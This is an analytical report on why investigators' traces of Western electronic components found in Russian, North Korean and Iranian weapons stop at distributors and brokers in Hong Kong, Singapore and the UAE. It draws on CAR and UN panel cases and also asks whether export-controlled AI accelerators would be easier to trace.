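# Why component traces end at brokers and distributors in Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE, and whether AI accelerators would be different

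## What is a component trace, and who handles a part on its way to the user?

A component trace is a reconstruction of who held a part, from the company that made it to the place where it was found. Investigators mostly trace parts from weapons. In the wreck of a missile or drone, they find commercial electronics with American, European or Japanese brand names, even though the country that built the weapon is under sanctions meant to keep such parts out of its arms factories. The war in Ukraine has made this familiar, and *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Russia still builds dozens of American- and European-made components into those missiles. Often a trace shows only the first sale or two and ends at a trading company in a place like Hong Kong.

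In 2023, for example, investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a private British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, found a Japanese-made component in the wreckage of a Shahed 136, an Iranian attack drone that destroys itself on its target. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes 2025), which Hayes wrote with CAR, gives the known history of the part.

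Field teams from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) first photograph every item and note the date and the coordinates of the site, according to CAR's *Field Work*. They look for markings on each part that give the brand, the model number, and any code for the date, the batch or the individual unit. A North Korean ballistic missile that struck Kharkiv in January 2024 held more than 290 foreign-made components of 50 models, and their markings pointed to 26 companies in eight countries and territories, according to CAR's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024). Only half of the components had a date code that the team could identify, but from those codes it concluded that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023.

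Next the investigators have to identify the maker. Many chip companies only design their chips and pay a factory in another country to produce them, so the brand shows which company to ask but not where the chip came from. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that AMD, the American processor company, had answered "dozens and dozens" of requests about its chips, except where somebody had covered or scratched out the identifying marks.

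The logo on a part may also be fake. Of 81 parts from North Korean missiles that CAR traced, 42 were counterfeit or suspected counterfeit, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the group's findings. The share was about a fifth for Russian weapons and 16% for Iranian ones. The 81 parts come from hundreds that were recovered, so the true share could be higher or lower. Manufacturers have some reason to disown a chip found in a missile, but others could check the faults they cite, such as wrong fonts, misplaced marks and date codes from before the company existed. A counterfeit part can't be traced through the company on its label, because that company never sold it.

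If the part looks genuine, the investigators send a trace request, which formally asks when an identified item was supplied and to whom. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sends these requests to manufacturers, suppliers, export licensing authorities and anyone else who helped supply or finance the goods. CAR's *A Case For Tracing* explains that the aim is to learn where and when the item left the last authorised holder and how an unauthorised one got it. No single recipient is likely to know all of that, since a manufacturer, for example, usually knows only about its own sale.

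Replies to trace requests vary widely in usefulness. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations read some of them for *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). AMD's replies gave the date of manufacture and, when the company had the information, the shipping date, distributor and intended end user. Intel, when asked about distributors, pointed to the list on its public website.

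The Japanese manufacturer confirmed that United Nations investigators had already seen the same model of component in drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. It also helped CAR establish that the parts came from a production batch sent in 2017 to a company in Hong Kong, with an electronics firm in China as the purported end user. The Hong Kong company was sanctioned only later.

Investigators next write to the buyer, then to whomever the buyer names, and so on until someone cannot or will not answer. That point is the dead end, and the last holder established by records is the last known custodian. For the part in the Shahed, Hayes's account goes no further than the Hong Kong company and the name of its supposed customer. It does not trace the part through the six years between that shipment and the wreck in Ukraine.

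Damien Spleeters, then CAR's deputy director of operations, told the Senate subcommittee in written testimony that Western chip companies have little view of their products "beyond one or two layers of distribution" (Spleeters 2024). So nearly everything after the first reply depends on the record-keeping and goodwill of firms the manufacturer may never have heard of.

### Serial numbers and lot codes

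Most small electronic parts carry a lot code, which is shared by every part in a production batch, or a date code. They have no serial number to identify the individual unit, which limits a trace from the start.

Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 voltage regulators under one lot code and sells 7,000 to a distributor in Singapore and 3,000 to another in Germany. An investigator finds the code on a regulator in a crashed drone. The manufacturer can name both distributors, but nothing on the part shows which one bought it. The investigator guesses Singapore, but that distributor sold its 7,000 to forty customers, and its invoices list the model and quantity but no lot code. The records are complete and accurate, yet they can't narrow the search beyond those forty customers. A serial number would leave one candidate at each step, provided that every seller recorded it. Conflict Armament Research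 likewise says that lot codes and serial numbers make an item traceable only if somebody registers them in a working record system.

Tracing the part in the Shahed was fairly lucky, because the part's batch led to a single company in Hong Kong. If the manufacturer had split that batch among twenty buyers, the first step of the trace might have failed too.

Manufacturers don't put a serial number on every part, mostly because they sell so many and the parts are so cheap. According to Thompson (2024), one of Texas Instruments' lawyers, the company, whose general-purpose chips are used in many kinds of equipment, sold more than 100 billion units in 2021 and 2022 together, and some of the chips that investigators have found in drones cost a few cents. It would be hard to justify asking makers of goods such as electric toothbrushes to log each chip at every sale. When CAR traced a signal relay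 from a North Korean missile to a manufacturer in the European Union, the company said it could not control where its products went, partly because parts were mass-produced without serial numbers.

A mark shared by many parts can still be useful to an investigator. Another Shahed, which came down in April 2023, held a power converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January of that year, less than fifteen weeks earlier. The date doesn't identify who bought the converter, but it shows that the drone's builders weren't relying on old stock, at least for that part.

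CAR gets around the ambiguity by asking about many parts at once and comparing the replies, which it calls triangulation. If a chip of one brand has eight possible buyers, a chip of another brand from the same drone has twelve, and one trading company is on both lists, that company deserves a closer look. The overlap does not prove that either chip passed through the company.

### Who sells parts to whom

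A part can change hands several times for ordinary reasons before it reaches a product. The clearest description of the sellers is in a fairly old American report, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, surveyed 387 companies and military organisations about counterfeit parts for the report.

Manufacturers sell directly to their larger customers. Texas Instruments earned about 75% of its 2023 revenue from direct sales, up from 35% in 2019. Other buyers go through an authorised distributor, which resells the manufacturer's products under contract. The contract may set the sales region and product lines and pass on the manufacturer's warranty, according to the industry definition in BAE Systems' *Identifying Authorized Suppliers and Establishing Material Traceability* (2020). Distributors are useful because manufacturers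 can have many customers whose orders are too small to justify a salesperson's time. Analog Devices, another American chip company, has 75,000 products and about 125,000 customers (Stout (2024)), and a workshop might need only fifty amplifiers.

The firm that buys the parts often isn't the one whose name goes on the finished device, because contract assemblers build circuit boards to order for other companies' products. Assemblers and their customers both buy parts based on forecasts, and when a forecast is too high, someone is left with unused chips. Some distributors buy back this surplus, and whatever they don't take goes on the open market.

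An independent distributor holds and resells stock without a contract with the manufacturer. The best case for using one is the repair of old equipment. The US Air Force put the F-15 fighter into service in 1975 and in 2010 still planned to fly it for many years, while an electronic part may be on sale for as little as two years. Whoever repairs an old aircraft or hospital scanner has to find chips that the manufacturer stopped making long ago. A broker finds and resells goods to order, often without holding any stock, and makes its money from shortages and awkward quantities. Halper (2015), in *Supply Chain Risk Mitigation Applications for the Grey Market*, gives as typical examples a chip that went obsolete in 1987 and twenty pieces of a current part that the authorised distributor doesn't have. He works in that trade and is advertising it, but buyers do have these needs.

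In practice, these categories overlap. Halper calls himself a broker in a passage about independent distributors. The Bureau of Industry and Security let companies classify themselves, then grouped independents and brokers as "unauthorized distributors" and warned that the label did not imply anything illicit. Of the 45 authorised distributors in the survey, 58% bought some of their parts from sources other than the manufacturer and its authorised sellers. Manufacturers also sold to independents and brokers. So when a trace reaches an authorised distributor, that firm may have bought the part from a broker.

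Manufacturers can block some of this trade. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Analog Devices barred its distributors from selling to resellers, brokers and freight forwarders. The company refused about 5,000 actual and potential customers as a result of this ban and a new process for spotting suspicious orders. Stout, who runs its trade compliance, told the Senate subcommittee that these sales were legal and that many of the buyers were probably not bad actors, but she thought the risk was too high. The ban covers the distributors' own customers but not anyone who buys from them.

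### Hubs, re-exports and diversion

Much of this trade runs through transshipment hubs, trading centres that import large volumes of goods to re-export them (send them on to other countries). The most important hubs here are Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

Diversion happens when goods pass to a user or a use that the seller or the licensing state did not authorise. With cheap chips it can be hard to say when this happened. US rules class some of the parts CAR has found in these weapons as EAR99, low-technology goods that anyone may export without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the buyer or purpose is prohibited. Manufacturers and governments have often told CAR that no export control applied to a part when it was sold. A chip can therefore cross two or three borders lawfully, through sellers who have little reason to ask questions, and be diverted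 only at the last sale, which is the hardest for a trace to reach.

### Who does the tracing

Governments trace parts for their own investigations but publish few of the results. Much of what the public knows comes from two other sources.

A panel of experts is a group appointed for the UN Security Council to investigate compliance with a particular sanctions regime. The panel on Yemen had seen the Japanese component in the drones of 2019, and without its work nobody would have connected those drones with a wreck in Ukraine. The panel on North Korea exposed Glocom, which appeared to be a Malaysian company but was a front for a firm in Pyongyang.

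The other is Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which began work in 2011 and has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Between February 2022 and April 2025 it sent more than 1,500 trace requests about missiles and drones recovered from the battlefield in Ukraine. As a private body, it cannot compel anyone to reply. Before it publishes a case, it gives any government it has asked for information 28 days to object. The parties can also contest a case after publication.

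CAR's evidence is unusually direct because its staff handle the wreckage themselves, but they see only some of the debris. CAR also tends to withhold the names of manufacturers and buyers while it works with them. This presumably helps it get answers, but it means outsiders cannot retrace most of its steps. The European Union and the German foreign ministry, which have an obvious interest in the sanctions, paid for CAR's report on the Kharkiv missile.

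### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to train and run AI models. It does simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is most of the computation a large model requires. Buyers usually get it inside a server, a data-centre computer that may hold several accelerators. Some governments restrict exports of the most powerful ones because they expect advanced AI to matter for military and economic strength, and a rival without enough computing power to fall behind. The United States has gone furthest, mainly targeting China. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed "attempts to slow China's push" to match America in AI among the main uses of export controls, along with keeping chips out of Russian missiles.

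Restricted servers have turned up in China anyway, and tracing how they got there involves the same work as tracing the parts in a Shahed drone. It should be easier in some ways, because an accelerator costs thousands of dollars while a chip in a drone may cost cents, and there are far fewer accelerators. But accelerators also pass through resellers and trading hubs, and a serial number doesn't help if a seller failed to record it. The questions are why the trail of an ordinary component stops at a distributor or broker in Hong Kong, Singapore or the UAE, and whether an accelerator's trail would stop in the same place.

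## How far do traces usually get?

Most traces stop early because most requests for information go unanswered. Between 2015 and 2019, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal responses (40%), some of which contained nothing useful. Most of the requests concerned weapons and ammunition, not electronics.

### Weapons and ammunition

CAR sent 1,933 of the requests (63%) to governments and the rest to manufacturers, brokers and other companies. Seven European states answered more than 95% of the requests they received, so many other recipients must have answered far fewer than 40%.

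CAR sorts the responses into three classes. An expansive response gives everything CAR asked for, or more. A permissive response gives less, but enough to continue the investigation. A dissuasive response gives nothing that would help. If CAR asks a government who bought a certain rifle, a reply with the buyer, the date and a copy of the contract would be expansive. A reply naming only the buying country would probably be permissive, and a letter saying that sales are confidential would be dissuasive.

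Most of the responses were permissive, and 26% of the permissive ones led CAR to send a request to somebody further along the supply chain. There were 1,238 responses in all, so permissive responses led to further requests in fewer than about 320 cases, or one for every ten requests sent. Some expansive responses may also have led to further requests. Not every reply needs a follow-up, since the investigator may already have learned everything.

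Missing records were another common obstacle. In 30% of the traces CAR attempted, somebody had destroyed or discarded the records, the holder said they had "expired", or the state or company that kept them no longer existed. The 30% and 40% figures can't be subtracted from each other because the first is a share of traces and the second is a share of requests, and one trace can involve several requests.

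The age of the weapons explains part of the 30%. Under the International Tracing Instrument, a UN agreement on tracing small arms, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons that CAR could date, 71% were more than 20 years old. Chips in drones are usually much newer, so age should be a smaller problem, though a trading company can lack records for other reasons.

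A stricter test is whether investigators found where the item left lawful hands. *Diversion Digest Issue 01* (2018), by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), reports that they did so in 1,072 of the 11,093 cases of diversion then in its database, or just under 10%. The 1,072 cases involved 735 weapons and 206,198 units of ammunition. *Mitigating Risks of Diversion* (Morrow, 2020), a talk on CAR's work, says the database covered more than 14,000 separate chains of custody by November 2020. The talk still gives just over 1,000 cases with a clear point of diversion, but that figure comes from the 2018 study, so it doesn't show that the success rate fell.

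It's unclear whether a chip should be harder to trace than a rifle. Rifles are often decades old, but they have serial numbers, the buyer is usually a government, and arms exports tend to leave paperwork. CAR reviewed 75 end-user documents, in which a buyer promises the exporting state to keep the goods. All of them named an end user, but some had other flaws, and only a third clearly named the exporter.

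The last lawful holder of a rifle is also easier to identify than that of a chip. Morrow said CAR most often finds that weapons were diverted after reaching their intended destination, for example when fighters capture them from an army. A trace can then succeed after one or two replies from governments. Chips usually go astray among distributors, according to Hayes, so a trace has to pass through several private firms to find out which one was responsible. Overall, the figures for weapons probably overstate how far chip traces would get.

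### Electronic parts from Ukraine

The later figures on electronics are less detailed. By February 2024, CAR had sent more than 1,000 trace requests from its work in Ukraine and received more than 350 responses, or about 35%, according to Spleeters's *Testimony before the United States Senate* (2024). It had by then taken apart more than 220 weapon systems and recorded more than 10,000 semiconductors. That is about one request for every ten chips, though one request can cover several parts and some parts have no usable markings.

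By April 2025, CAR had sent at least 1,500 requests to manufacturers, which are usually the easiest companies in the chain to find. If the 35% consists mostly of their replies, it measures only how often a trace gets started, and the rate among the distributors and brokers that come next could be quite different.

The 35% also leaves out answers CAR was still waiting for. *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*, an article in the American trade newsletter WTTL, reports on a briefing in which Spleeters described CAR's procedure. CAR sends the manufacturer photographs, markings and details of the find, and allows 28 days for an answer. The two sides agree on what CAR may do with the information. CAR then summarizes the answer and gives the company another 28 days to correct the summary. Some companies help on condition that CAR doesn't publicly name their distributors.

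In practice companies take much longer than 28 days. AMD took until March 2024 to answer 16 requests from November 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Intel took between one and 14 months to answer 31 requests, and more than two-thirds of the answers took at least six months. It is unclear how many requests Intel received in total, so its response rate is unknown. If three firms in a row each took six months, CAR would wait a year and a half for their answers.

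Two manufacturers had given CAR no findings. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 and had sent no results by July 2024. Analog Devices had received 20 and had not engaged with CAR by March 2024. In a 2022 count of foreign components in Russian weapons, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found more parts from these two companies than from any other American company. So the overall response rate depended heavily on how a few legal departments responded.

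Manufacturers' responses also depended on politics. The subcommittee found that Texas Instruments began to act on the requests only after a hearing with a witness from CAR was announced. By September 2024 Thompson, the company's lawyer, was describing "very active and productive conversations" with CAR, according to Export Compliance Daily. Thompson added that the company had to work through confidentiality questions, because a trace involves information about many customers. Analog Devices contacted CAR in July 2024 and asked it to resend the requests, explaining that it had learned the US government trusted CAR. The response rate from manufacturers has probably risen since, but that doesn't tell us much about brokers, which have less to fear from a Senate hearing.

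Even a low response rate can produce useful results. CAR used trade records and the first 350 or so replies to identify more than 200 unsanctioned companies "of interest" with some link to buying or moving semiconductors. About half were outside Russia. Spleeters therefore rejects the claim that common chips are impossible to trace. CAR has an obvious stake in that argument, and a company of interest is only a lead. Still, investigators can evidently learn a lot about a network without completing a trace.

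### What a UN panel can ask

The panel of experts on North Korea, appointed for the Security Council, did not do much better than a private organisation, if at all. More than half of its requests for information went unanswered, and it called member states' cooperation "patchy", according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021).

The panel's figure cannot safely be compared directly with CAR's 40%, because the panel also asked about ships, bank accounts, overseas workers and universities, and some of its questions were politically awkward. The panel's count, like CAR's, includes unhelpful replies. For example, when the panel asked China about joint research by Chinese and North Korean universities, China answered that no prohibited cooperation existed, which CAR would probably call a dissuasive response.

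A panel may write to almost anyone. Security Council resolution 1874, which created the North Korea panel in 2009, directs it to gather information from states, UN bodies and "other interested parties". The resolution urges all of them to cooperate and share what they know, but it gives the panel no power to search an office, summon a witness, demand a company's invoices or fine anyone who ignores a letter. A government could use its own police or customs powers to get the records, but the panel depends on that government being willing.

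The UN Panel of Experts on Libya had similar limits. According to its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024), the panel visited 12 countries but needed permission to enter Libya, where the authorities granted its experts six-month multiple-entry visas only once during that mandate. It also delayed a planned trip to Benghazi, partly because the UN was short of money for travel. In an earlier report (2019), the panel complained that it lacked access to financial data in certain member states. This seriously hampers a trace, because a bank transfer may reveal a buyer whom the seller won't name.

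A panel has some leverage because it can publish its findings and correspondence and recommend action to the Security Council. A government may care about being listed as uncooperative, but a small trading company that can close and reopen under another name has less to lose. Panels also exist only as long as the Council renews them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024, and the panel's work ended soon afterwards.

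### The chance of getting through several links

A trace to the final user needs a useful answer at every link, so its chance of success falls with each additional link. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder gives a useful answer with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance of getting through two links is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For three links it is 6.4%, and for four it is about 2.6%.

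Real replies are not independent, so these percentages are not forecasts. Suppose instead that 40% of traces run entirely through firms that always answer, and the other 60% entirely through firms that never do. The average response rate at each link is still 40%, but now 40% of traces get through four links. To estimate how many traces will finish, we need to know both the average response rate and whether firms that answer tend to deal with one another.

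The chance of getting replies from two countries depends partly on which countries they are, because response rates vary. If a rifle passed through two of the European states that answer at least 95% of trace requests, the chance that both would reply would be at least 90%, even if the replies were independent. For a part that passed through two places with poor response rates, the chance might be close to zero.

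The response rate may also fall along the chain, which would make the simple calculation too optimistic. The first letter goes to a well-known manufacturer with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The third might go to a three-person broker that has never heard of CAR and whose customer expects discretion. Nobody has published response rates for each step, but a decline seems likely. With made-up rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, only 0.8% of traces would get through three links.

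Many parts can also pass through the same firm. Hayes reports that traces across hundreds of component supply chains, with parts from different manufacturers, led to a handful of large distributors. If one of those distributors cooperates, dozens of traces that would otherwise stop there may be able to continue, so its decision matters far more than any one manufacturer's.

This affects how much investigators gain from finding more parts. A drone contains many chips, so CAR can start many traces from one wreck. Ten independent traces, each with the same 6.4% chance of getting through three links, would give about a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten chips went through the same distributor and it doesn't answer, the chance is zero. CAR could still identify that distributor by triangulation, but not its customers.

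## What did investigators find when a trace reached a hub?

Investigators sometimes learn the names of a Hong Kong distributor's customers, but the trace still stops a step or two later. The most detailed published accounts come from CAR and the UN panel of experts on Yemen. The panel's accounts are easier to check because it publishes serial numbers, dates and many of the company names that CAR would withhold. Hong Kong is the hub in most of these cases, while Singapore and the UAE come up only once or twice.

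### European parts in North Korean missiles

In 2024, CAR's field teams examined the navigation systems of three North Korean ballistic missiles that had struck Ukraine, one in March and two in September. Two of the parts came from the same company in the European Union. Hayes describes their route without naming the companies. The manufacturer made one part in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and shipped each the following month to the same distributor in Hong Kong. The goods then went to a Hong Kong logistics company, and the listed end users were three wholesalers in China.

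The exports were legal, which is common for parts in North Korean weapons. The UN panel on North Korea examined the Unha-3, a rocket with American, British, South Korean and Swiss parts. Except possibly for one type, those parts did not breach UN sanctions, according to NK News' *Parts from U.S., UK and SK in North Korean rocket*.

Most traces identify fewer than four companies in a row, but two parts are a tiny share of a missile. Conflict Armament Research linked 75% of the foreign components in the missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024 to companies incorporated in the United States and only 16% to European companies. North Korea may well have bought the American-branded parts through other traders.

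The evidence is strongest for the first sale, which the manufacturer made itself. The wholesalers' names are weaker evidence, because a listed end user is whoever somebody put down as the final customer, and wholesalers normally resell what they buy. CAR's diagram of the trade shows the wholesalers as the last known custodians, followed directly by the February 11 Factory in North Korea, which CAR identifies as the builder of the missiles. CAR doesn't describe any record of a sale from a wholesaler to the factory.

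CAR does give reasons to look closely at two of the three wholesalers. The one it calls Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows for cross-border business with North Korea since at least 2009. Kim Jong-il, then the country's leader, reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. That suggests a long relationship, but a visit about ten years before the European company shipped the first part is weak evidence about who bought that part. CAR reports no such history for Wholesaler B, but picked it out because it was a customer for the components from both the March missile and the September ones.

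How much that overlap means depends on how big a customer Wholesaler B is. If its name is on 60% of the distributor's shipments of these parts, it would turn up in two independent traces 36% of the time, even if it had never sold anything to North Korea. At 5% of shipments, that would happen once in 400 times. CAR hasn't published Wholesaler B's share, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

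The trace ends with three candidate wholesalers. CAR doesn't mention a reply from any of them, and it's still unclear which, if any, sold the parts on, and to whom. Hayes reports no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew about such transactions or took part in them.

### A Japanese part through Hong Kong, and one through Singapore

The Japanese component that CAR found in a Shahed drone came from the batch sent to Hong Kong in 2017, and the Yemen panel had very probably already traced it. Annex 15 of the panel's report (UN Panel of Experts, 2020) lists the commercial components found in the delta-wing drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. The only Japanese one is a flow monitor, which measures how much liquid passes through a pipe, from the company Oval.

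In July 2017, Oval monitors with serial numbers matching those in the wreckage went to a company in Hong Kong, which exported them to a company in Shenzhen, the Chinese city across the border. CAR doesn't name the manufacturer in its case, but the type of drone, the country, the year and the first destination all match the Oval case.

The panel wrote that the Hong Kong company exported the monitors to Shenzhen, which would make the Shenzhen company the last known custodian. Five years later, CAR called the Shenzhen company only the "purported" end user. The panel doesn't explain how it knew about the second shipment. If it had a customs record, the monitors probably did arrive in Shenzhen, but if it had only the Hong Kong company's word or a name on an order form, they could have gone elsewhere.

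Unlike most small parts, these monitors had serial numbers, which helped at the first step, but the trace still stopped one sale later. Nobody has reported who bought the monitors from the Shenzhen company. The first recorded attack with these drones came in May 2019, less than two years after the shipment, while CAR's find in Ukraine came about six years after it. A buyer may have bought a large quantity and kept it in stock, although several buyers could have shared the batch.

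One matching monitor had gone through Singapore. According to the panel's list, it went in 2013 to a company there, which exported it to Malaysia. The one-sentence entry has the word "inspected" where the panel must have meant "exported". It names neither company and gives no date for the shipment to Malaysia.

This is very little evidence for judging how traces fare in Singapore. The Washington Institute (2020), an American think tank, summarised the panel's findings and listed intermediaries in Hong Kong, Bangkok, Athens, Tehran, Muscat and Abu Dhabi, but none in Singapore. Perhaps fewer of these parts pass through Singapore, or investigators have had less luck there. The entry does suggest that the drones' builders got the same model of part by at least two routes, so blocking the Hong Kong route might not have stopped them.

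### Jet engines and steering motors in cruise missiles

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, claimed the attack, but the panel concluded that they had not launched it, partly because the plants were out of range from their territory. Three other missiles came down in the desert near Abqaiq. The engines in this type of missile were unlicensed copies of the TJ100, a small jet engine from the Czech company PBS Velká Bíteš, but the panel found four genuine PBS parts in the wreckage.

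The four parts, two ignition boxes and two governors, had serial numbers that matched three complete engines PBS built in 2010, according to the UN Panel of Experts (annex 16, third paragraph). PBS sold all three to China Feixiang Aviation Science Technology in Hong Kong, in two transactions in August 2010 and November 2011. The company bought 75 of these engines in total.

This is about as far as a serial number can take a trace. The number on an ignition box led to a named buyer some eight or nine years after the sale, evidently because someone had recorded which box went into which engine. The panel then asked China where the 75 engines had gone, but had received no answer when it reported in January 2020.

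We can only infer how the genuine parts got into the copied engines. The panel suggested that these engines might be early prototypes. Someone may have bought complete engines, taken them apart to learn how to copy them, and used leftover parts in the first copies. The sales records don't show whether this was the Hong Kong company, one of its customers or someone much further down the supply chain.

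The missiles also had small steering motors that seemed to come from Maxon, a Swiss manufacturer. Someone had tried to remove the markings from one, but the panel could still read a number and asked Switzerland about it. According to the panel's next annual report (UN Security Council, 2021, para. 80), a company in Hong Kong had received the motors in 2017. The Swiss authorities had blocked further exports to that company because they feared the goods would help to spread advanced weapons.

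The panel then asked China about this. China answered that the company did not exist at the stated address and that there was no record of it importing such motors in 2017. This is hard to reconcile with the export to Hong Kong. The buyer may have given a false address and picked up the goods from a freight company. The motors may have entered Hong Kong under another description, or never arrived there. China may also not have searched very thoroughly. The panel did not choose between these explanations, so the last known custodian is a company that China, the government best placed to find it, says it could not locate.

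Paragraph 81 describes a similar case involving Dutch jet engines. In November 2019 and February 2020, the US Navy seized surface-to-air missiles from two dhows (traditional cargo boats). The missiles' main engines were gas turbines from the Dutch manufacturer AMT. The panel linked the engines to two shipments that companies in Hong Kong received in 2017 and 2019. The Dutch export licence stated that the engines should not be resold or re-exported. China replied that the company whose name the importer had used ceased to exist in 2014.

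If that is right, somebody imported jet engines in the name of a company that had not existed for about three years, and perhaps five. The ban on resale was of little use if the company it was meant to bind no longer existed. These engines needed an export licence, so officials could examine the sale beforehand, which they can rarely do with a cheap chip. The trace still got no further than it would have for an ordinary component.

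### Cargo with the labels still on it

Investigators can sometimes learn more from cargo seized in transit than from parts in a wreck, which have lost their boxes, invoices and shipping labels. In January 2019, the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthis seized nearly three tonnes of drone parts in Jawf, a province in northern Yemen. The load included two types of engine that the panel knew from Houthi drones, along with ignition units, exhausts and propellers.

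The panel used the shipping labels and the air waybill to work out the route. A trading company in Guangzhou sent the parts by truck to Hong Kong. A logistics company there sent them by air through Bangkok to Muscat, Oman, where someone collected them on 2 December 2018. The named recipient was a company with an address in Muscat. About a month later the parts were in Jawf.

The panel wrote in paragraph 62 of its main text that the shipment came from a company in Hong Kong, but the annex shows that this company handled the freight and that the exporter was in Guangzhou. Without the waybill, the trace might have pointed to a freight company that never owned the parts. The same could be true of other traces that end in Hong Kong, including the one for the European parts, where a logistics company also had the goods after the distributor.

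The panel asked Oman who was behind the consignee and had received no response by January 2020. According to paragraph 77 of the next year's report, Oman identified the individual behind the company and reported that the shipment was "exported" (the panel's quotation marks) to the Salalah Free Zone, in the south of the country, on the day it was collected. The panel was still trying to find out who had the parts after Salalah and how they reached Jawf.

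The most detailed case in the UAE was also a seizure. In early November 2018, someone tried to send 60 servo actuators, motors that can move a drone's control surfaces, from Japan through Abu Dhabi to Sana'a, the Houthi-held capital of Yemen, but the authorities in Abu Dhabi stopped them (the panel's 2020 report, paragraph 63). The air waybill named a consignee in Abu Dhabi, whose phone number also belonged to a business offering road transport between the UAE and Yemen. The commercial invoice named a buyer in Sana'a.

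The invoice allowed the panel to continue the trace beyond Abu Dhabi. The panel linked the buyer to three companies in Sana'a that seemed to share an address. One of them advertised drone parts, and its website went offline after the panel started asking questions. If the motors had got through and later been found in a wreck, an investigator with only the waybill would have had a last known custodian in Abu Dhabi and little else.

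The panel was less sure what the motors were for. It thought they were likely meant for drones or remote-controlled explosive boats, but it had not found this model in the wreckage of a Houthi drone. It had seen motors from the same manufacturer in an Iranian-type drone that crashed in Afghanistan in 2016 and in the cargo the US Navy seized in November 2019. A company that sells rubber goods and car parts could have had other customers for the motors.

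The UAE also comes up in the supply of Iranian drones to Russia, but the evidence there is about payments. Hayes draws on widely reported email leaks to describe a UAE company that took payments, partly backed by gold transfers, under agreements to supply components and metals for drone production. The leaks show how the money may have moved, but not which distributor sold any particular chip. Even with the Abu Dhabi seizure, there is much less evidence for the UAE than for Hong Kong, and neither UAE case begins with a part from a recovered weapon.

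### Why these traces stopped

None of these accounts describes a company openly refusing to answer. The most common explanation in the UN cases is that an answer was still pending. Oman had not replied by the first report but had by the next. China had not replied about the Czech engines, and the panel couldn't tell whether China was still checking or had decided not to answer.

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen withdrew its January 2020 report and issued a new version in April because one of its letters had not reached a UN member state. The correction, in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020), doesn't name the state, but the list of drone components was among the parts that needed updating. Only one item on that list, a South Korean motor, was awaiting a reply from a government, so the state is probably South Korea. If so, the January version made South Korea look slow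 to reply when it had not received the letter.

A seller may also have no record of its customer to give investigators. In the clearest example, one of the seized boats carried 160 German air rifles, which the panel thought were for training. According to paragraph 87 of the 2021 report, a dealer in Lebanon sold them in 2019 to an "undocumented client".

In the Swiss and Dutch cases, the panel had a company's name, but China's answers suggested that it would not lead to the buyer. This is worse than a missing record, because investigators may spend a year on a name that the buyer chose to mislead them. The wholesalers in CAR's traces are a milder problem. They may be real companies that bought the parts, but they are implausible as final users.

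Traces also end at resellers outside the hubs. The delta-wing drones had an Irish carburettor from a batch of 500 that Tillotson made in 2011. Small lots from that batch went to resellers across Europe and the United States as spare parts, and investigators could not trace the carburettor any further. The trace of an Italian fuel regulator led to a company near London, and the panel was still waiting for its reply. Hong Kong is the most common dead end in the cases described here, but a trader in Europe with no useful records would be just as hard to trace past.

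A few traces did get past a reseller. The drones' Swedish ignition coils had gone in 2016 to an agency in a flat in Pune, India. The agency had not replied to the panel by the time of the first report, but a year later the panel had information that the coils had gone on to a company in Iran (paragraph 82). The panel also traced a German engine from an earlier type of Houthi drone through Greece to Tehran, using a packing list with the engine's number and papers for the re-export from Greece. However, the recipient in Tehran was a logistics company acting for someone else.

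Progress was slow even when governments cooperated. Between the panel's two annual reports, the traces of the Swiss motors, the Swedish coils and the cargo in Muscat each advanced by about one link. At that pace, some traders may close before a trace reaches them. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organisation, noted in its review of a later panel report that states said they had ways to detect illicit transfers, but the panel had received no information on any investigations that followed.

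## Why do records stop at the distributor or the broker?

A trace can stop at a firm that has nothing to hide. It sold an ordinary part to an ordinary customer, and nobody required it to record which part went to whom. Traces also stop because a buyer gave a false name or a seller went out of business. But much of the information is missing because the manufacturer never had it.

### What the manufacturer can't see

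The European maker of the signal relay (a small electrically operated switch) from a North Korean missile replied to CAR in January 2025. According to Hayes's summary, the reply gave four obstacles to tracing the relay: missing serial numbers, the relay's many civil uses, the maker's several distribution partners, and onward sales that the maker couldn't see, including online sales.

Because these parts have so many uses, a seller can't tell from an order what they are for. A lift company and a missile factory might both want 500 of the same relay. This also makes the parts harder to trace years later. If only a few kinds of company used a part, an investigator with a list of buyers could quickly rule out most of them. With a general-purpose relay, almost every company on the list is a plausible customer.

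Tracing a part is more work when a manufacturer has several distributors, because each keeps its own records and can separately refuse to share them. The manufacturer has no contract with anyone further down the chain. If a distributor sells 200 relays to a repair shop and the shop sells 150 leftovers on a website, nobody has to tell the manufacturer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, writes that tens of thousands of independent distributors and brokers have set up websites to trade chips outside the authorised channels. The figure is loose and the association's members compete with these sellers, but even a tenth as many firms would be too many for one manufacturer to watch.

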